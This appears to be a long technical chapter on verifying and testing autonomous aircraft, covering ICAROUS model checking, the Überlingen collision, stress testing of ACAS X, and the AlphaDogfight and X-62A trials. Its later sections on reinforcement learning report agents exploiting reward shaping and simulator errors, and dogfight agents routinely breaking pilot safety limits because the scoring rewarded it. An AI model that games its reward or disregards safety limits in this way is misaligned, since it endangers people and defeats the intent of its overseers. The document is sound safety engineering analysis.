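Its Traffic Monitor predicts when another aircraft will come too close, and its Trajectory Manager plans paths around closed areas. Both pass information to Cognition, the decision-making module, which activates Guidance to send commands to the aircraft. Cognition contains a handler, a small program, for each task, such as take-off or landing. Each handler has a trigger condition, and when several of these conditions are true, the handler with the highest priority among them runs.

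After take-off, the handler for the flight plan did not start as intended, and the developers had added code to start it manually. In 2024 Humphrey and Muñoz, in *Preliminary Application of Formal Verification to an Autonomy Architecture for Unmanned Aircraft*, looked for the cause with the model checker SPIN. They modelled Cognition, Guidance and Pycarous, the program that runs ICAROUS in simulation. They left out the Traffic Monitor and the Trajectory Manager, so the model had no other aircraft and no closed areas. They found three errors, one after another:

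1. The flight-plan handler was waiting for the mission state to become "flight", but nothing ever set that state. They made the take-off handler set it.
2. The flight-plan handler now started, but it kept restarting and sending the plan again. They made it send the plan once and then stay active.
3. When landing took over, Cognition marked the flight-plan handler as finished without running its closing step. They made Cognition run that step first.

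Simply running the model exposed all three errors. The checker confirmed them with counterexamples and proved that the repaired model met the requirements. It could not finish checking that the aircraft reaches all its waypoints in order, even for a plan of fixed length, so the researchers checked only the last two waypoints.

Humphrey and Muñoz then put the repairs into an experimental version of the real code, which passed 43 of the developers' 44 integration tests. The test it failed checks interactions with the Traffic Monitor, which the model did not include, and they had not found the cause of the failure when they wrote the paper. The model also runs the modules in a fixed sequence, whereas the version meant for flight runs them in parallel, and differences in their timing occasionally make tests fail.

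### Parts that conflict while working as designed

A programmer could correct the ICAROUS errors, but conflicts can also arise between parts that each meet their requirements. Suppose a learned planner, trained to save fuel, proposes turning left to avoid an oncoming aircraft. A rules engine, a program that checks proposals against written rules, rejects this because the rules of the air prescribe a right turn. If little has changed, the planner may propose the left turn again. If this happens once a second at a closing speed of 100 metres per second, the aircraft are 500 metres closer after five seconds. The design therefore needs to specify what the aircraft does after a rejection.

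Two protective functions can also give opposite commands. A boundary monitor might order a left turn away from closed airspace while the detect-and-avoid system orders a right turn away from traffic. If each takes over whenever its own limit is closer, the aircraft may weave along its original course. Giving one monitor fixed priority prevents the weaving but can sacrifice the other's protection. Designers can sometimes remove such a conflict in advance. For example, TCAS, the collision-avoidance system on airliners, receives the aircraft's height above the ground so that it does not order an avoidance manoeuvre when the aircraft is too low.

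When two aircraft meet, whether one's manoeuvre is safe depends on what the other does. If they meet head-on, they separate if both turn right or both turn left, but if one turns right and the other left, they move to the same side. A proof that one operator's agent is safe therefore depends on software that another operator may have written. In the collision-avoidance system TCAS, the two aircraft's computers coordinate so that one orders a climb and the other a descent.

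### The Überlingen collision

On 1 July 2002 a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 freighter collided at night near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. TCAS had given the two crews compatible orders. The timeline in the FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200* shows how the aircraft still came to descend together:

| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of traffic |
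| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS orders the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend; the Boeing's crew obeys TCAS, and the Tupolev's crew obeys the controller |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction |
| 22 | TCAS orders the Boeing to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports its descent by radio, but the controller does not hear |
| 8 | TCAS orders the Tupolev to climb faster |
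| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

Either the controller's plan or the TCAS plan would probably have worked alone. Both aircraft had been at 36,000 feet, so if the Boeing had stayed level, the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below it. The aircraft would also have separated if both crews had followed TCAS. The TCAS designers assumed crews would respond within five seconds and would not manoeuvre in the opposite direction. The controller's plan depended on the Boeing staying level.

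Investigators concluded that both crews had followed their own operators' procedures. The Tupolev's manual gave priority to air traffic control, and the Boeing operator's training gave it to TCAS. Germany's accident investigation bureau, the BFU, still counted the Tupolev's continued descent and the controller's late recognition of the conflict among the immediate causes. Its *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) also criticises the international rules as incomplete and partly contradictory. Under one rule, pilots were to use their "best judgement", although TCAS could work as intended only if they always followed its instructions.

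Other protections failed that night too. The controller was working alone at two workstations, and maintenance had disabled the visual conflict warning and the main telephone system. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger on their own screens and tried eleven times to call.

TCAS could reverse its orders during an encounter, but its designers restricted when it could do so, to prevent frequent reversals. One condition required the aircraft to be already more than 100 feet apart in height in the new direction, so two aircraft descending together with less than 100 feet between them could not meet it. The BFU found that the conditions for a reversal were not met.

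A model checker applied to one aircraft at a time would probably have missed this conflict, because "always obey the controller" and "always obey TCAS" are each easy to prove of a single agent. The checker would have needed a model that included both aircraft and a controller who could give any instruction at any moment. There had also been a warning in service seventeen months earlier, when two Japan Air Lines jets came very close after one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS. Sudden evasive manoeuvres seriously injured nine people.

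### What to check again after an update

When engineers change one part, the other parts' proofs remain valid if the new version still provides the old guarantee and needs no new assumptions. Dennis and colleagues apply this principle in their method. Engineers repeat the model checking if they change the agent, but if their knowledge of the environment changes, they repeat only the deduction that uses it.

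| Change | What to check again | What can usually stand |
|---|---|---|
| One rule in the agent | all the agent's properties, because rules interact, and its response time | proofs about the planner and flight control |
| One of the 45 ACAS Xu networks | every property of that network, and any proof about whole encounters | proofs about single advisories from the other 44 |
| A slower radar | the sensor's guarantee and the timing of the whole chain | agent proofs that contain no time limit |

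Retraining a network to remove one failure can change every parameter, so developers cannot limit the new checks to that failure. These proofs are now quick to repeat. The best solvers take less than two minutes per problem and could redo all 186 ACAS Xu checks in about six hours, but repeating simulated encounters and flight tests takes far longer.

The right-hand column of the table is reliable only if engineers have written down every assumption. In ICAROUS, a repair to the flight-plan handler may have upset an interaction with the Traffic Monitor that nobody had modelled. Where people are part of the system, an update also changes what they have to do. After the Überlingen collision, engineers let TCAS reverse its orders in more cases where one aircraft follows another up or down. They also replaced the order "adjust vertical speed", which pilots sometimes followed in the wrong direction,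 with "level off". According to the FAA, both changes needed extensive validation in Europe and the United States, and the new version appeared in June 2008, almost six years after the collision.

### Learned agents under a rules engine

Some designs from 2026 try to make safety independent of the learned parts. One is Zheng and colleagues' proposal to surround a language model with conventional checkers. Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) describe a more elaborate system from their company, MSBAI, in *GURU*. Learned agents propose actions, a rules engine compares each important action with fixed limits, and a validated physics program or detect-and-avoid algorithm makes the final decision.

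The strongest evidence for GURU comes from engineering and space operations. With one attempt at each of 100 aircraft shapes it had not seen before, the system raised the share of airflow simulations that reached a stable solution from under 1 per cent to 74 per cent. This result is useful to aircraft designers but provides little evidence of safety in flight. In another test, a learned model combined with validated orbit calculations estimated the risk of collisions in space better than four other methods. For aircraft control, the evidence comes from simulated teams of 200. Several mechanisms for controlling a nuclear reactor are still research targets, and Grosvenor and colleagues do not present these applications as equally mature demonstrations for certification.

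The division of authority is sensible, since a learned agent's mistake should not reach the controls unchecked, but the validated algorithm still needs correct and timely inputs. Grosvenor and colleagues also write that developers can add new agents without disturbing the working ones. ICAROUS has a similar modular design, and Humphrey and Muñoz warn that this modularity makes new capabilities easy to add but the whole system harder to verify. Even an agent that is never wrong could take computing time from the others, and on the survey aircraft a three-second delay was enough to break the 150-metre limit.

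## How simulation is used to look for failures

A simulator can run the whole aircraft, with the sensor, agent, planner and flight control exchanging messages as they would in flight. It can therefore expose the late reports and conflicting commands that proofs about individual components leave out. Engineers use simulation in three ways, and they can easily conclude more from a result than it supports.

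| Use | What engineers do | What a result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating a failure rate | fly the system through a large random sample of situations | a rate for situations drawn in the same way, in the same simulator |
| Searching for failures | steer the simulation towards trouble | that a particular failure can happen in the simulator; finding none proves little |
| Checking a proof's assumptions | compare the simplified world in the proof with a more detailed one | that an assumption is wrong, or that the two models agree on the flights compared |

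### Encounter models

To estimate how often a collision-avoidance system fails, engineers need random encounters that resemble real ones. They generate these from an encounter model, a statistical description of how aircraft move when they are close together. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) reviews the models that preceded ACAS X, the successor to TCAS. Researchers built those models from nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States.

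The researchers found the encounters in the tracks, extracted quantities such as altitude, speed and rate of turn, and fitted two networks of probabilities, one to generate the starting positions and speeds and one to generate the change from each moment to the next. Both preserve the links between quantities. Aircraft at higher altitudes tend to fly faster, so a model that drew altitude and speed separately would produce unrealistic traffic. When air traffic control is involved, the model generates the two flight paths together, because a controller's instruction to one pilot often depends on the other aircraft.

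In Monte Carlo simulation, researchers draw many encounters at random, simulate the system in each and count the failures. If the system fails in k of N encounters, the estimated failure rate is k/N. A failure is usually defined as a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Katz, Moss and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than one in ten of these would be an actual collision.

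The failure rate measured in simulation depends heavily on which encounters are simulated. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) reproduces results from MIT Lincoln Laboratory. On one set of about 6 million encounters, a near collision occurred in one of every 4,600 with TCAS and one of every 5,700 with ACAS X. On a different set of 100,000, the figures were one in 24 and one in 53. ACAS X did better on both sets, but its failure rate was about 100 times higher on the second.

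These are also rates per encounter, whereas regulators set limits per flight hour. Suppose an aircraft has one encounter of the first kind every 1,000 hours. With ACAS X, it would have a near collision about once in 5.7 million hours and a collision less than once in 57 million hours. If the same aircraft and software operated somewhere ten times busier, both rates would be ten times higher.

The results also depend on how the people in the model behave. According to the review by Katz and colleagues, simulations suggest that TCAS cuts the risk of collision by a factor of about 62 if both aircraft have it and respond to its orders. At Überlingen both aircraft had it, but one crew followed the controller instead. For new types of aircraft there may be no recorded traffic to learn from, in which case experts have to supply the probabilities.

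### How importance sampling saves runs

Plain Monte Carlo simulation needs many runs to estimate the probability of a rare failure. The relative error of the estimate is roughly 1/√k, where k is the number of failures observed, so an error of about 10 per cent requires 100 failures. If one encounter in a million ends in a collision, seeing 100 collisions takes about 100 million runs.

Importance sampling makes dangerous events more common in the simulation and then corrects for having done so. Each run gets a weight:

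weight = probability of the run in real traffic / probability of the run in the simulation.

The estimated failure rate is the sum of the weights of the failed runs, divided by the total number of runs.

Suppose the survey aircraft collides only if the other aircraft turns towards it at the last moment and the tracking software has lost that aircraft. Each event happens in one encounter in 1,000, independently of the other. The engineers make each happen in half of the simulated encounters.

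| Event | Real probability | Simulated probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late turn | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2 | 0.002 |
| Lost track | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2 | 0.002 |
| Both, and so a collision | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 4 | 0.000004 |

In 300 runs they would expect 75 collisions. The estimate is 75 × 0.000004 / 300, or one in a million, the correct probability. Its relative error is about 10 per cent, the same as for 100 million plain runs.

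That saving depends on the engineers knowing what causes collisions. Suppose another five encounters in a million end in a collision because the other aircraft climbs unusually fast, and nobody thought to make fast climbs more common in the simulation. The true rate is then six in a million, but 300 runs will almost certainly include no collision of this kind, so the estimate will still be about one in a million. Statisticians call the method unbiased because the average over endless repetitions would be right, but nearly every study of this size would underestimate the rate by a factor of about six.

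Engineers can use early simulation results to choose which scenarios to run next. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023), on road vehicles, describes running an ordinary random sample of scenarios first and then drawing more like the most critical ones. This helps if the first sample contains a near miss or worse of each important kind.

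### A ranking that reversed

Simulation is more reliable when it compares two designs, because both can face exactly the same encounters. *DAA for an Autonomous Delivery Drone* (Callari, Kamon and colleagues, 2026) uses it to compare two methods for choosing which way Amazon's MK30 drone should dodge. The drone detects other aircraft at less than a kilometre and has at most 20 seconds to respond. One method steers directly away from the point where the intruder is expected to pass. The other steers away from the whole plane in which the intruder is likely to be, roughly the plane containing both aircraft's directions of flight, because cameras measure direction well and distance badly.

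They simulated 10,000 encounters with and without each manoeuvre:

| Intruder | Collisions with no manoeuvre | Steering away from the point | Steering away from the plane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot-air balloons | 566 | 1 | 1 |
| Helicopters | 234 | 38 | 16 |
| Fixed-wing aircraft | 118 | 22 | 12 |
| Ultralights | 62 | 20 | 5 |
| All | 980 | 81 | 34 |

The risk ratio, the number of collisions with the system divided by the number without it, was 8.3 per cent for the simpler method and 3.5 per cent for the other. The collisions with the system include 48 that the manoeuvre itself caused with the simpler method and 9 with the other.

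Neither percentage describes real airspace, because Callari and colleagues did not weight the encounters by how often each type of aircraft occurs. Balloons are easy to avoid and account for more than half of the collisions that happen without a manoeuvre. If they were excluded, the risk ratios would be about 19 and 8 per cent. The published 95 per cent upper limit of 4.6 per cent for the better method accounts for random sampling error but not for errors in the mix of traffic.

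Even the ranking depended on the assumption that the drone could move up to 30 metres in any direction from its route. When Callari and colleagues allowed only 15 metres up or down, the simpler method did better, with a risk ratio of 8.8 per cent against 12.7 per cent. The method based on the plane usually makes the drone climb or descend, so the tighter limit halved the distance it could use.

### Adaptive stress testing

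Engineers can learn little from a failure rate about how the failures happen. Lee, Kochenderfer and others introduced adaptive stress testing in 2015 to find the most likely ways for a system to fail. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a high reward. In adaptive stress testing, the program earns reward by making the system under test fail.

Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X for the FAA while it was still in development:

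1. The program starts a simulated encounter between aircraft that all carry ACAS X.
2. At each simulated second it selects a disturbance, which is anything uncertain that the system under test does not control. In these experiments, the disturbances were the pilots' own manoeuvres, such as a turn or a faster descent.
3. The simulator moves the aircraft. It returns the likelihood of that disturbance under the encounter model, the distance between the aircraft, and whether a near collision has occurred.
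4. The program receives a reward and starts the encounter again, up to 2,000 times. It goes back more often to choices that have worked well.

The reward for a complete run is

log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ + R if there is a near collision, or − d if there is not.

Each p is the likelihood of one disturbance, R is a fixed bonus for finding a failure, and d is the closest distance between the aircraft. The −d term guides the program towards danger before it has found any failure. R is large enough that the program ranks sequences that end in failure above those that don't, and it ranks the failures by likelihood alone. For example, the natural logarithms of the probabilities add up to −6.9 for three mildly unusual manoeuvres with a probability of 0.1 each, and to −9.4 for one very unlikely manoeuvre at 0.0001 followed by two ordinary ones at 0.9. If both sequences end in a near collision, the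 program ranks the first higher.

To decide what to try next, the program picks the disturbance with the highest value of

Q + c √(ln N / n),

where Q is the average reward that has followed this choice, N is the number of visits to this point in the encounter, n is the number of times the program has made this choice there, and c is a constant. The square root favours choices that the program has seldom tried.

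The FAA supplied ACAS X as a compiled program whose internal state the researchers could not see or set, so they controlled the simulator's random number generator instead. Because the same starting numbers, or seeds, always reproduce the same flight, the search could return to any point by replaying them. The developers could replay each failure the same way.

The search found near collisions in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters and 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters. In a separate comparison on two-aircraft encounters, plain Monte Carlo found none in the same computing time. In one failure, the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds a pilot took to respond to an order to climb. The climb therefore began from below the other aircraft, and a reversal came too late. In some three-aircraft failures, each aircraft received conflicting messages from the other two, and all three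 were ordered to fly at the same vertical rate. The ACAS X developers already knew of this problem, which arises because the aircraft coordinate in pairs.

Lee and colleagues also searched for encounters in which ACAS X fails and TCAS does not. Starting from 2,700 encounters, they found 28 such failures. A reverse search found 39 in which only TCAS failed. ACAS X alerts later to avoid unnecessary alarms, which left too little time in some encounters with fast climbs or descents. ACAS X is safer overall, but knowing about these failures is still useful to designers.

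The 18 per cent is the success rate of the search, not the failure rate of ACAS X, because the program chose the pilots' manoeuvres to cause failures. In the other 82 encounters, there may have been no failure to find, or the search may have missed one. The simulated sensors had no errors and the pilots always followed instructions after a fixed delay, so the search could not find failures that start with a bad measurement or an ignored instruction.

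### Choosing which drone tests to run

Detailed simulations are slow, so newer tools try to reserve them for promising tests. In an annual competition, entrants look for arrangements of obstacles that bring a drone running PX4-Avoidance, an open-source obstacle-avoidance program, within 1.5 metres of an obstacle. A single simulation can take several minutes. *Pseudo-Random UAV Test Generation Using Low-Fidelity Path Simulator* (2025) describes an entry that first tried each arrangement in a crude simulator that was about ten times faster.

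In *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs*, Shrinah, Bennett and Eder (2026) replaced the crude simulator with a small neural network trained on 2,716 detailed runs. A constrained random generator had produced those runs, and about 10 per cent of them came within 1.5 metres. When the network chose the tests, 375 of 900 (42 per cent) came that close.

The network's predictions were typically off by 0.7 to 1.5 metres on the competition's routes, a large error compared with the 1.5-metre limit. Shrinah and colleagues therefore checked every selected test in the detailed simulator. They didn't run the tests that were filtered out, so they would have missed any dangerous arrangement that the network wrongly predicted to be safe.

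Language models can also write test scenarios. In *LLM-Agents Driven Automated Simulation Testing and Analysis of small Uncrewed Aerial Systems* (2025), a system based on these models turned requests such as delivering emergency supplies after a disaster into 25 scenarios. Two authors rated each scenario for relevance and usefulness. Their ratings are much weaker evidence than a count of the failures the scenarios exposed.

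### The Liverpool simulation laboratory

Simulation can also test the assumptions behind a proof. After proving properties of its aircraft agent with a model checker, the Liverpool team connected the same agent to a detailed simulation, described in *Certification of a Civil UAS* by Cameron, Webster and colleagues. FLIGHTLAB, an engineering program, calculated the motion of a light aircraft. X-Plane, a commercial flight simulator, supplied the terrain and the view. A modified air traffic control game, London Control, added other aircraft based on recorded traffic. A central hub passed data between these programs, and the agent flew a simulated flight from Aberporth in Wales to Sumburgh in Shetland.

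The researchers took a turn rate of 0.83 degrees per second from this simulation and added it to the simpler model behind their 500-foot proof. They would probably not have got that number from the design, because the autopilot's designers had aimed for 3 degrees per second in large turns. The avoidance turn was only about 11 degrees, and the autopilot probably banked less for such a small change.

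*Towards Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Formal Model Checking and Simulation*, a companion paper by Webster, Cameron and colleagues, reports that the original model predicted a separation of 944 feet in the hardest case, with the shortest sensor range. If the model overstated the separation by 309 feet at that range, as it did at the longest, the true figure would be 635 feet, still above the limit. One more simulated flight, at the shortest range, could have replaced this guess with a simulated result.

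Agreement between two models is also weak evidence for any assumption they share. Both models gave the avoidance software the intruder's exact position, so comparing them could not show the effect of a poor sensor. Cameron and colleagues planned to add realistic sensor errors and run the scenarios many times, but noted that even billions of runs could miss a critical failure. They saw this as a reason to use proof as well.

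*Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) presents a method for estimating a limit on how far a simple mathematical model can differ from a detailed simulator in each state and for each command. Engineers then design a controller that works despite a difference of that size. The guarantee is probabilistic and applies to the detailed simulator, but the real vehicle may differ from both the simulator and the mathematical model.

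### What scenario coverage measures

Engineers need a way to decide when they have tested enough. One measure they use is scenario coverage, the share of a defined set of situations that the tests have included. They commonly define the set by listing the quantities that describe the operating domain, dividing each into ranges called bins, and counting each combination of bins as one situation.

For the survey aircraft, the list might contain the other aircraft's distance, bearing, heading, speed and climb rate, plus wind, visibility and battery level. With five bins each, these eight quantities give 390,625 combinations, and four more quantities would raise the total to 244 million. Engineers often test only some of the combinations, for example enough to cover every pair of bins from different quantities at least once. Eight quantities give 700 such pairs, and a single flight covers 28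 of them.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) expects to require something similar for learned components. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) quotes the planned rule that test data must cover the whole operating domain with enough "completeness and representativeness". Completeness concerns which combinations of conditions the data include, and representativeness concerns whether those combinations occur in realistic proportions. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) applies both checks to simulated near collisions. It checks representativeness first because adding data to correct the proportions changes the combinations and would invalidate an earlier completeness check.

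Tests can cover every bin without covering every situation, just as they can run every line of code without examining most of an agent's decisions. One test can represent a whole bin only if the aircraft behaves the same way throughout it. Engineers sometimes test the worst case in a group and assume that the easier cases are safe. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) reports that this assumption generally fails for autonomous cars, which can pass a critical test but fail a less critical one. An aircraft agent could do the same if it turned promptly to avoid a close intruder but kept changing its plan for a distant one.

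The order of events also matters, but a list of bins usually leaves it out. Quantities that nobody thought to vary matter too. The Liverpool simulations, for example, missed the agent's outdated fuel reading because the aircraft always had plenty of fuel. Varied inputs don't guarantee varied behaviour. In the 2026 drone competition, the tests from Shrinah and colleagues had the most varied obstacles of the four entries compared on all three routes, but ranked third or fourth for variety in the flight paths.

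People who build scenario libraries and formal operating domains accept that nobody can list every situation. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) argues that conventional testing has the same problem, and that engineers have developed systematic ways to cover the essential cases. A written domain shows engineers which tests are missing, because each empty bin is a test they can run, while even a million unplanned flights would not produce such a list.

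Engineers can also check the library. *What Did I Learn?* (2025) describes two measures that de Gelder and colleagues proposed for road vehicles: how much of the operating domain the recorded data cover, and how much of the recorded data fit the library's categories. If 3,000 newly recorded encounters all fit, the 3/n rule gives 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one new encounter in 1,000 falls outside the library.

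This is a good answer for common situations, and it makes a library much better than an arbitrary set of tests, but it is less convincing for very rare situations. Showing that fewer than one encounter in a million falls outside the categories would take 3 million recorded encounters, and an encounter can fit a category but differ in the detail that causes the crash. Designers can also shrink the domain by removing unlikely combinations. This is safe when a combination is physically impossible, such as a hot-air balloon at 200 knots, but riskier when it is only rare.

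### Measuring simulator fidelity

All of these results depend on the simulator's fidelity, which *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) defines as how accurately a model represents selected properties of the real system. A simulator can therefore model turns accurately and radar poorly. *PASS* (2026), which presents an image simulator for precision landings, acknowledges that looking realistic is not enough.

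Some simulators also give different results when the same test is repeated, which makes their errors harder to measure. The drone competition deals with this by averaging the drone's closest distance to an obstacle over three runs, but an average can hide a crash. If a drone hits an obstacle in one run and clears it by 2.5 metres in the other two, its average clearance is about 1.7 metres, so the test would not count as dangerous.

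Replaying recorded events is a direct way to measure a simulator's fidelity. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes a check on BluebirdDT, a simulator for testing AI air traffic controllers. Researchers gave it the instructions that trainee controllers had issued in a British training college's simulator and compared the resulting flight paths. They accepted errors of up to 500 feet vertically and 2.5 nautical miles sideways, each half the required separation. If two aircraft had the maximum sideways error in opposite directions, they could be 5 nautical miles apart in one simulator and in the same place in the other. The researchers examined some aircraft by hand to make sure that errors had not created or removed a conflict.

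A simulator's average error can hide large errors in the scenarios that matter most. *Model-Free Assessment of Simulator Fidelity via Quantile Curves* (2025) proposes estimating how the error varies across scenarios, without knowing how the simulator works. For example, an engineer might learn that the simulated separation between two aircraft is within 40 feet of the real one in 90 per cent of scenarios, but that the margin must widen to 300 feet to cover 99 per cent. The second figure is more useful for safety, but estimating it takes many more real flights.

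Small comparisons can make a simulator look better than it is. In *FlightDiffusion* (2025), a drone performed nine manoeuvres 20 times each in simulation and 20 times each in reality. The success rates did not differ significantly, and the paper calls overall performance "statistically equivalent". But the lack of a significant difference does not show that the rates are the same, because even 20 successes out of 20 would be compatible with a failure rate of about 14 per cent.

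The developers of ACAS Xa, the version that replaces TCAS on airliners, flew 279 scripted encounters between real aircraft and used the data to correct and validate their simulation tools. Katz and colleagues note in their 2025 review that such flights must keep the aircraft safely apart at all times. The developers could therefore compare the simulator with real flights in safe encounters, but not in the near collisions it was built to study.

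## From the simulator to the real aircraft

When developers train an agent in a simulator, the simulator's errors can affect how the agent flies and distort its test results. Learned air-combat agents need far more practice than real aircraft can provide, because flight data are scarce, costly and often classified. *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* (2026) describes simulation as the standard solution and notes that more of what an agent learns carries over to a real aircraft when the simulated aircraft, sensors and weapons closely match the real ones.

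### How an agent learns to fly

Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, describe an agent that Lockheed Martin trained to fight a single opponent at close range in a simulated F-16. They used reinforcement learning:

1. Fifty times per simulated second, a neural network receives the position, speed and attitude of both aircraft.
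2. It sets the ailerons, elevator, rudder and throttle.
3. The simulator moves the aircraft and awards points.
4. A training program adjusts the network's parameters so that actions that led to more points become more likely.

The training program looks for the parameters with the highest expected value of

(r₁ + αH₁) + (r₂ + αH₂) + …

where r is the reward at each step, H measures how varied the network's choices are, and α sets how much variety counts. Without the second term, the network might settle on the first manoeuvre that worked and stop trying others.

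An untrained network almost never gets into a firing position, so it would learn very little from rewards for hits alone. The developers therefore added rewards for pointing the nose at the opponent and penalties for being in the opponent's sights or flying too low. DeMay, White and colleagues (2022) warn in *AlphaDogfight Trials* that this technique, called reward shaping, often rewards behaviour nobody intended.

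The altitude penalty for Lockheed's agent shows how a scoring system could encourage dangerous flying. The agent had three networks with different fighting styles and a fourth that chose among them. This fourth network earned up to 5 points per step for a firing position and lost at most 4 for flying too low. The agent could therefore gain points by diving towards the 1,000-foot floor for a shot, although crossing the floor lost the fight. The version Lockheed entered in the contest never crossed it in 300 evaluation fights. Two later versions differed only by a day of training. One never crossed the floor and the other crossed it three times in 300 fights, a difference that may be due to chance. By the 3/n rule, even no crossings in 300 fights is compatible with a true rate of one in 100.

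Reinforcement learning can exploit a simulator's mistakes because

score in the simulator = score on the real aircraft + error,

and training raises only the score in the simulator. Suppose one tactic wins 70 per cent of fights both in the simulator and in reality. Another wins 80 per cent in the simulator, because the simulated aircraft rolls into turns too quickly, but only 50 per cent in reality. Training will favour the second. More training can make this worse, since the program has more chances to find situations in which the simulator is wrong.

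One remedy is domain randomisation, which varies the simulator's properties from fight to fight so that a tactic cannot depend on any one of them being exactly right. Pope and colleagues left this and imperfect sensors for future work.

### The AlphaDogfight Trials

DARPA ran the AlphaDogfight Trials with eight teams to find out whether software could learn close-range air combat. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory built the simulation around JSBSim, an open-source model of aircraft motion, and supplied practice opponents. The laboratory trained the best of these by self-play, in which an agent fights saved earlier versions of itself and is added to them once it wins often enough.

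An agent did damage by keeping its opponent inside a narrow cone extending 3,000 feet from its nose. The damage per second was

(3,000 − d) / 2,500,

where d is the distance in feet, between 500 and 3,000. There were no bullets to aim, and the agents did not have to decide when to fire. A fight lasted at most 300 seconds.

The finals took place on 18–20 August 2020. Heron Systems beat Lockheed Martin by 16 kills to 4, then won all five fights against an F-16 pilot, call sign Banger, who flew in a virtual-reality headset. DeMay and colleagues attribute Heron's success to aggressive, very accurate head-on gun attacks. Banger survived the first passes only in the last fight. Winning five fights out of five is compatible with a true win rate as low as 55 per cent against that pilot under those rules.

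The rules favoured software in at least one important way, by giving the agents the opponent's exact position, speed, attitude and remaining health, with no sensor noise. DeMay and colleagues acknowledge that this "perfect state information" was unrealistic. The cone extended only one degree to each side of the nose, or about 52 feet at its far end, so a one-degree sensor error could have made a perfectly aimed shot miss.

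The simulation also left out two safety rules that human pilots follow in training. They must not pass within 500 feet of each other or fire from more than 135 degrees off the target's tail, a limit that rules out head-on shots. Daniel Javorsek, the programme's manager, says in Aviation Week's article *DARPA* that both aircraft "were violating routinely". The Center for Public Integrity's *Round One* (2020) likens the agents' flying to "playing chicken".

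The head-on attacks follow directly from the scoring. Two of the three networks in Lockheed's agent earned points for aiming at the opponent from any direction, and Pope and colleagues report that both learned to attack from all sides, including head-on. The limits on such attacks would not apply in a real war, so the tactic may be a good one there, but Banger argued that the limits still build habits in human pilots. An agent has no such habits unless its developers put the limits into the simulator or enforce them another way.

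The computer running the agent also affected the results. Pope and colleagues found that identical networks given identical inputs produced outputs that differed by about one part in a million on different types of graphics processor. At 50 commands a second, these differences sometimes grew enough to turn a win into a loss. They suspected that rounding was the cause, and dealt with the problem by training the networks on inputs cut to six decimal places and commands cut to two. For a real aircraft, this means testing the agent on the processor it will use in flight.

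### The X-62A

AlphaDogfight was a preliminary to DARPA's Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme, which put agents on the X-62A, a modified F-16 that can imitate the handling of other aircraft. Safety pilots on board can disconnect the agent.

Edwards Air Force Base's *DoD artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot fighter jet* reports 12 test flights between 1 and 16 December 2022. The agents flew a real aircraft against simulated opponents, so they could practise fighting with no risk of hitting them. DARPA's agents fought at close range, while agents from the Air Force Research Laboratory fought beyond visual range. Both groups' agents had to stay inside real airspace boundaries. Engineers could switch agents in minutes, and could revise an agent using flight data and fly it again within hours.

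Trimble reports in *Four AI Agents Tested For First Time On X-62A* that agents from four companies flew over a 17-hour period. DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) describes several flights over several days, so the 17 hours are presumably flying time. Ryan Hefron, DARPA's programme manager, said the team had met no major problems but had seen some differences from the simulated results, as it expected. He did not say how large the differences were.

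In 2023 the agents flew against crewed F-16s. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the ACE team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. The team started with defensive manoeuvres and moved on to nose-to-nose attacks, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour.

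A distance of 2,000 feet is four times the 500-foot training limit. But if 1,200 miles per hour was the closing speed, two aircraft on a collision course would cover that distance in 1.1 seconds, so a safety pilot would have to recognise trouble well before they were that close.

Kohler writes that the safety pilots never had to use their switch during the dogfights. This is encouraging, but it covers only the dogfights and leaves out the X-62A's automatic safety trip system, which can take control away from the agent when the aircraft exceeds a preset limit. Kohler does not say how often this system tripped, how often an agent broke a training rule, or who won the fights.

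### Adding sensors and missiles

*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), written by a test pilot of remotely piloted aircraft, notes that the X-62A's tests left out real sensors, contested environments, uncooperative opponents and missions other than air-to-air combat. It argues that the United States needs a faster way to discover what such AI agents can and cannot do.

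Testers have since filled in part of that list. Lockheed Martin reports in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test* that its agents intercepted crewed jets using live data from an infrared sensor. In another test series, HAVE HOLIDAYS, the Air Force Test Center tried out safety rules meant to keep agents within limits set by users.

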